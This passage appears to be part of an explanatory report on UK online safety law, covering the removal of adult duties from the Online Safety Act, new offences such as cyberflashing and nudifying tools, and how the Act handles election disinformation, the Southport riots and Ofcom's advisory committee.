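- They may remove lawful posts or ban users only where their terms of service allow it.
- They must enforce the terms they have set.
- They must offer adults tools to avoid certain content, including content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders and abuse based on characteristics such as race or sex.
- They must let adults verify their identity and filter out users who have not.

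A platform that bans the promotion of eating disorders must still enforce its ban, so it still has some incentive to err towards deleting the recovery diary. But it now also breaks the law if it routinely deletes posts that its terms allow. A platform with no such ban may leave everything up if it offers the filter. Reset's worry about platforms recommending harmful posts remains, because the filter does not protect users who never find the setting.

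The removal went against the DCMS Committee, which had wanted to improve the adult duties. It also made one of the eight accepted recommendations pointless within eight months, because Parliament no longer had any designated adult harms to approve. The Act does not include the "must balance" test either. Instead, companies must have "particular regard" to free expression, which is only slightly stronger than the wording the committee had criticised. The committee had more success on harms to children. It had backed the Joint Committee's call to name the main ones in the Bill itself. Ministers refused in March 2022, but the Act names them.

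Some peers thought ministers had removed too much. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote a letter asking for the restoration of the requirement that platforms assess the risks to adults. The Act contains a narrower version, which requires the largest services to assess how likely adults are to encounter the kinds of content that the filters cover.

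None of these replacement duties was in operation in late 2026, because the Category 1 register had been delayed. The Act's protection for adults still rested on its duties about illegal content. In a January 2026 debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, complained that the previous government had "fudged" the Act, leaving adults only partly protected, and only from illegal content.

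### Harms that later became crimes

If platforms only have to act on illegal content, Parliament can protect adults by making more content illegal. The DCMS Committee named several lawful harms that it wanted the Bill to cover, and Parliament has since made most of them crimes.

| Harm | Law in England and Wales in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cyberflashing (sending someone an unwanted picture of genitals) | A crime since January 2024 |
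| Encouraging serious self-harm | A crime since January 2024 |
| Sending flashing images to trigger an epileptic seizure | A crime since January 2024 |
| Sharing intimate deepfakes (realistic fake images) without consent | A crime since January 2024 |
| Creating or requesting an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent | Crimes under sections 66E and 66F of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 |
| Making or supplying "nudifying" tools | New offences in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 |
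| "Breadcrumbing" (lawful posts that signal an interest in child abuse) | No specific offence |

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended making cyberflashing and encouraging self-harm criminal offences in July 2021, before the committee proposed doing so. When Knight questioned Boris Johnson on 17 November 2021 at the Liaison Committee, where select committee chairs examine the Prime Minister, Johnson promised to put both harms in the Bill. Ministers accepted the cyberflashing offence in March 2022, noting that the Prime Minister had already indicated support for it, but were still considering the self-harm offence. Knight's question probably did more for the cyberflashing offence than the report the committee published two months after he asked it.

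The committee had reported the view of Clare McGlynn, a law professor, that the law on intimate images should depend on the victim's lack of consent and not on what the offender wanted. The new basic offence of sharing an intimate image follows that principle, but for cyberflashing, prosecutors must prove that the sender meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or sought sexual gratification and was reckless about causing them.

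A new crime also changes what platforms must do, especially if ministers make it a priority offence. Companies must take proactive steps against priority offences, but for many others they need to act only once they know about the content. Cyberflashing and encouraging self-harm became priority offences in January 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025 Debate* (2025) records a minister, Kanishka Narayan, presenting the change to MPs. According to the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the government announced on 12 January 2026 that it also intended to make creating and requesting intimate deepfakes priority offences.

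Parliament has gone further on nudifying tools than the committee asked. In 2022 the committee wanted platforms to deal with the images. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, also targets the people who make, adapt or supply the software. Hanson and Levitt, the ministers responsible, linked the ban to the government's strategy on violence against women and girls and to an amendment by a Conservative peer, Baroness Bertin. They did not mention the committee's 2022 report.

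The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lists a duty on platforms to take down, within 48 hours, intimate images shared without consent. The Act is coming into force in stages. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives 29 June as the start date for the first group of provisions. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, gives guidance to police on the nudification offences.

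Breadcrumbing is harder to criminalise. The NSPCC, a children's charity, had told the committee that abusers post innocent-looking pictures of children as a "shop window" to find one another before moving to private sites. The committee asked for a definition of illegal content that took account of context and named breadcrumbing, but the Act does not name it. A law against the pictures themselves would also criminalise parents who post holiday photographs, so a prosecutor would need to prove intent.

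## Disinformation and elections in the Act

When ministers removed the adult duties in November 2022, they also removed most of what the Bill would have done about false information. The DCMS Committee had opened its first inquiry on that subject five years earlier, and much of its concern was about elections.

### What the committee wanted for elections

The committee's interim report, published in July 2018, described evidence of a long Russian campaign to influence British elections and referendums. Its clearest figures came from the United States, where Russians ran more than 3,000 adverts on Facebook and Instagram during the 2016 presidential election to promote 120 Facebook pages. The campaign reached 126 million Americans, but the figures do not measure how many votes it changed.

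By February 2019 the committee had concluded that British electoral law was "not fit for purpose", as Wiggin (2019) reported. Parliament had written the rules for leaflets and posters, which anyone can see. An online advert may appear only to a few thousand people chosen by age and interests, and rival parties may never learn it existed.

The committee wanted online campaign material to carry an "imprint", a line naming whoever was behind it, as printed leaflets already did. It also wanted a searchable public record of political adverts, a separate category for digital spending in campaign accounts, and action on foreign money, including small digital payments that are hard to trace.

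In May 2019 the government promised to introduce imprints and to consult on transparency in online advertising and on foreign spending. In July the committee accused ministers of ignoring its recommendations and demanded legislation within six months. Parliament passed the Elections Act almost three years later.

| What the committee wanted | What the Elections Act 2022 did |
|---|---|
| Imprints on online campaign material | Required them, from November 2023 |
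| A searchable public record of political adverts | Nothing |
| A separate category for digital spending | Nothing |
| Action on foreign money | Limited overseas campaign groups to £700 of spending in the regulated period before an election |

An imprint helps the person who sees the advert, but a journalist who wants to know whether a party promised one thing to pensioners and the opposite to students needs a record of all the party's adverts. Facebook has kept such a library for UK political adverts since 2018, though it does so voluntarily.

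The committee can claim little credit for imprints. The government was already planning them when the interim report came out, according to National Technology News' *DCMS report tackles technology democracy and social media*, and the Electoral Commission, which oversees elections, had been asking for them since 2003. The Electoral Reform Society (2019), which was also pressing for wider reform, welcomed the final report but pointed out that it echoed many of its own calls from earlier that month.

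### How false information dropped out of the Bill

The Online Harms White Paper proposed that companies should "minimise the spread of misleading and harmful disinformation", as quoted by the Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises Ofcom.

In July 2020 the DCMS Committee published a report on false information about Covid-19 and warned that the planned law might not cover misinformation. The committee had heard about hoax cures and a theory linking the virus to 5G phone masts, which had led people to attack telecoms engineers.

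That December, ministers said the law would cover false information only if it could cause significant physical or psychological harm to an individual. A post recommending bleach as a cure for Covid would meet that test. A post giving the wrong date for an election would probably not, because losing the chance to vote, though serious, is not an injury.

In January 2022 the committee recommended that the Bill cover electoral interference and voter suppression to close this gap. Ministers kept the narrower definition, and the Act still defines harm as physical or psychological. After they also removed the adult duties, platforms no longer had a general duty to deal even with the post about bleach unless it was illegal or harmful to children, which confirmed the committee's 2020 warning.

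### What the Act contains on false information

Ofcom told MPs in April 2025 that the Act does not explicitly identify disinformation or misinformation as harms that services must address. Four of its provisions are nevertheless relevant:

- Section 179 created the false communications offence. A person commits it by sending information they know to be false, without a reasonable excuse, and intending it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience.
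- Foreign interference, a crime under the National Security Act 2023, is a priority offence. Every service must assess the risk of it and take measures to prevent users from encountering it.
- Section 165 requires Ofcom to promote media literacy, which includes helping people to judge whether content is accurate and to understand disinformation.
- Section 152 requires Ofcom to maintain an advisory committee on disinformation and misinformation, which had to publish a report within 18 months of being set up.

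The Law Commission, not the DCMS Committee, proposed the false communications offence. The provision on foreign interference is closer to the concerns the committee raised in 2018. But ministers announced it in July 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the war explains the timing better than a report from four years earlier.

### A false claim about polling day

Suppose that two days before a general election, someone on a large platform falsely tells voters in one town that their polling day has moved from Thursday to Friday. Thousands of people share the post.

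A local activist who wrote the post to make a rival party's supporters miss the vote would have known it was false, but he probably wouldn't have committed the false communications offence, because he wanted people to stay at home, not to suffer psychological or physical harm. The offence might apply if he had invented a violent attack at a polling station to terrify people. It would not apply in either case to neighbours who believed the claim and passed it on.

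Platforms have trouble applying the offence too, since they can see what a post says but not what its author knew or intended. X asked Ofcom for clear examples. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), Ofcom declined because examples would lead to an "insufficiently nuanced" approach, and admitted that the offence would not be easy for companies to identify.

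The activist may have broken electoral law. Since the Elections Act 2022, the crime of "undue influence" has included deceiving voters about how an election is run. But undue influence is not a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, so the platform would at most have to remove the post after learning of it, and by then polling day might have passed.

The platform's duties are much stronger if an agent of a foreign state wrote the same post to keep people from voting. That would be foreign interference, and the platform should already have systems to stop users from seeing it. But the connection with the foreign state is hard to prove, because the post itself won't show it. Ofcom has written to a parliamentary committee that neither it nor the companies have the deep expertise on this, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that covers parliamentary papers. Someone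 in government would have to pass the information on quickly.

Ofcom's media literacy work might teach a voter to check the date with the Electoral Commission, but it gives Ofcom no power over the post. Ofcom published recommendations to online services and broadcasters in June 2026 and has promised to track their adoption by 2029, but it cannot enforce them, as Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Kate Davies, Group Director, Strategy and Research, Ofcom* (2026) records. The advisory committee cannot give orders to platforms either.

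The remaining protection is the platform's own rules. If a large platform bans false information about voting, the Act's Category 1 duties will eventually require it to enforce the ban consistently, but it can also drop the rule. Voters misled by a false post suffer the same loss whoever wrote it, yet the Act gives them strong protection only against posts from a foreign state.

### Whether the law should cover lawful falsehood

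The case for leaving lawful falsehoods out of the Act rests partly on who would decide what is false. In its evidence to MPs, the Free Speech Union gave the example of the theory that the Covid-19 virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. In 2020, a report on conspiracy beliefs by the fact-checking charity Full Fact included the claim that the virus was made in a laboratory, and platforms suppressed discussion of the subject. Facebook lifted its ban on the claim in May 2021, as the US government began investigating a possible laboratory accident. If the law had required platforms to act on health misinformation in 2020, they would have had even more reason to suppress a theory that deserved investigation.

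Elections make this problem worse. Parties often accuse each other of lying about taxes or immigration. Ministers choose Ofcom's chair, and Ofcom would supervise how platforms handled arguments between those ministers and their opponents.

The DCMS Committee came to share some of the concern about official power over speech. In 2024 it questioned the accountability and reach of the National Security Online Information Team, formerly the Counter Disinformation Unit, a government team that monitors false information online. It asked for an independent review of the team's activities, but the government refused.

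The difficulty of judging truth is a poor reason to ignore a false post about polling day, because officials publish the date of an election and nobody can reasonably dispute it. Parliament could require platforms to act on false statements about when, where and how to vote without asking Ofcom to judge a party's manifesto.

Full Fact's *Our policy calls* argues that the Act contains "no credible plan" for misinformation beyond its few narrow provisions. Campaigners often cite the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, even where the content is legal.

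Platforms could label posts or recommend them less instead of deleting them, as the DCMS Committee had proposed in 2022. By Meta's own account, 95% of people did not go on to view content that it had labelled as false, but this figure doesn't show what those people ended up believing. These measures make a mistake less harmful, but somebody still has to decide which posts get the label, so the objection about judging truth remains.

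### The Southport riots and the 2025 report

On 29 July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, people were posting online that the killer was "Ali Al-Shakati", a Muslim asylum seeker. Police confirmed the next day that the name was false. Riots followed in several parts of the country, many of them aimed at mosques and migrants.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee investigated, and reported in July 2025 that Channel3Now, a website presenting itself as a news channel, had published the false name alongside genuine police statements. Within an hour, 270 accounts on X had mentioned the name, and their posts had received nearly 3 million impressions.

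The committee concluded that the Act would have made little difference even if it had been fully in force. This is convincing for the false name, since most people who repeated it probably believed it, but less so for the calls to violence that the committee also described. Many of those were illegal, so the Act's duties on illegal content, which did not begin until March 2025, would have applied to them.

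The committee recommended new duties on platforms to assess and report on the risks from legal but harmful content, particularly how recommendation algorithms help spread it. This brought back part of the approach that ministers had dropped in 2022. The committee also wanted platforms to recommend content less often if fact-checkers had found it misleading and it could cause significant harm.

The committee wanted a new law on generative AI, which produces text, images or video on request. Providers would have to assess for Ofcom how far their systems could create or spread illegal, harmful or misleading content, explain their safeguards, and label what their systems produced. One witness told the committee that a very basic program could generate 1,000 versions of a false message and use data on readers' reactions to keep improving them.

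The report also returned to a question that the DCMS Committee had raised in 2018 when it described social media companies as "not merely platforms but curators of content". It acknowledged that making them publishers in law would have major consequences, and asked only for the government's position. The law firm Wiggin's article *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms* wrongly treats the report's description as a call for that change.

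The government and Ofcom replied on 17 October 2025, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *3rd Special Report* (2025). Both refused to widen the duties on misinformation and algorithms, according to MLex's *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms* (2025). The government also rejected a new law on generative AI, saying the Act already regulated AI-generated content and services. But Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) notes that Ofcom had told the committee the legal position was "not entirely clear".

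Ministers and the regulator also disagreed about false information. Ofcom's Mark Bunting told a hearing in April 2025 that the Act had no provisions to deal with disinformation apart from setting up the advisory committee, Computer Weekly reported. In May 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan was still calling the Act a "strong, proportionate framework" for tackling it, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Disinformation* (2026). Both descriptions are too simple, because the Act does impose a duty on foreign interference, but that duty doesn't cover most false claims.

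Ofcom consulted on a measure for crises like the one after Southport. Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026) reproduces an April answer in which Narayan said platforms would be expected to analyse their own performance after a crisis. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted more, and by May 2026 it was again urging the government to adopt its recommendations and legislate.

### The advisory committee's report of October 2026

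Ofcom set up the section 152 committee in April 2025 and named it the Online Information Advisory Committee. The charity Full Fact objected in *Disinformation and misinformation must remain the primary focus of Ofcom’s Committee* (2025) that the name would also cover football results and cupcake recipes. Ofcom replied that the old name had not described the committee's whole role, and that false information would remain its main focus.

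Ofcom chose Lord Allan of Hallam as chair. As Richard Allan, a Facebook vice president, he had appeared before the DCMS Committee in November 2018. The members include Will Moy, who ran Full Fact until 2023. In November 2025 they issued their first advice note, on fraud, calling for more detailed data on financial harms and better protection for children and teenagers, according to MLex's *Online platforms in UK should strengthen fraud measures, advisory body says* (2025).

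On 13 October 2026, the Online Information Advisory Committee published the report that the Act requires. It noted that the draft Bill had proposed both the committee and powers for Ofcom over legal but harmful content. Ofcom did not get those powers, so the committee's members had to work out what useful advice they could give a regulator with such a narrow role.

They took the threat seriously, quoting the Rycroft Review, a 2026 inquiry into foreign financial influence in British politics, which found that the country was already experiencing "information warfare" and that its defences were "worryingly weak". But they thought overreacting to false information might be even more dangerous than the false information itself. They argued that no open society could eliminate false information, and that asking what Ofcom was doing about misinformation was much like asking what it was doing about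 people making mistakes on the internet. They preferred work on specific harms, such as fraud and foreign interference.

This is a sensible warning against vague demands for action. But false voting information is a very specific harm, so focusing on specific harms is also a reason to deal with it.

The report used the government's definition of disinformation, which is false or manipulated information that someone deliberately creates and spreads to deceive people, either to cause harm or for political, personal or financial gain. That wording comes almost unchanged from the government's 2018 reply to the DCMS Committee, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter.
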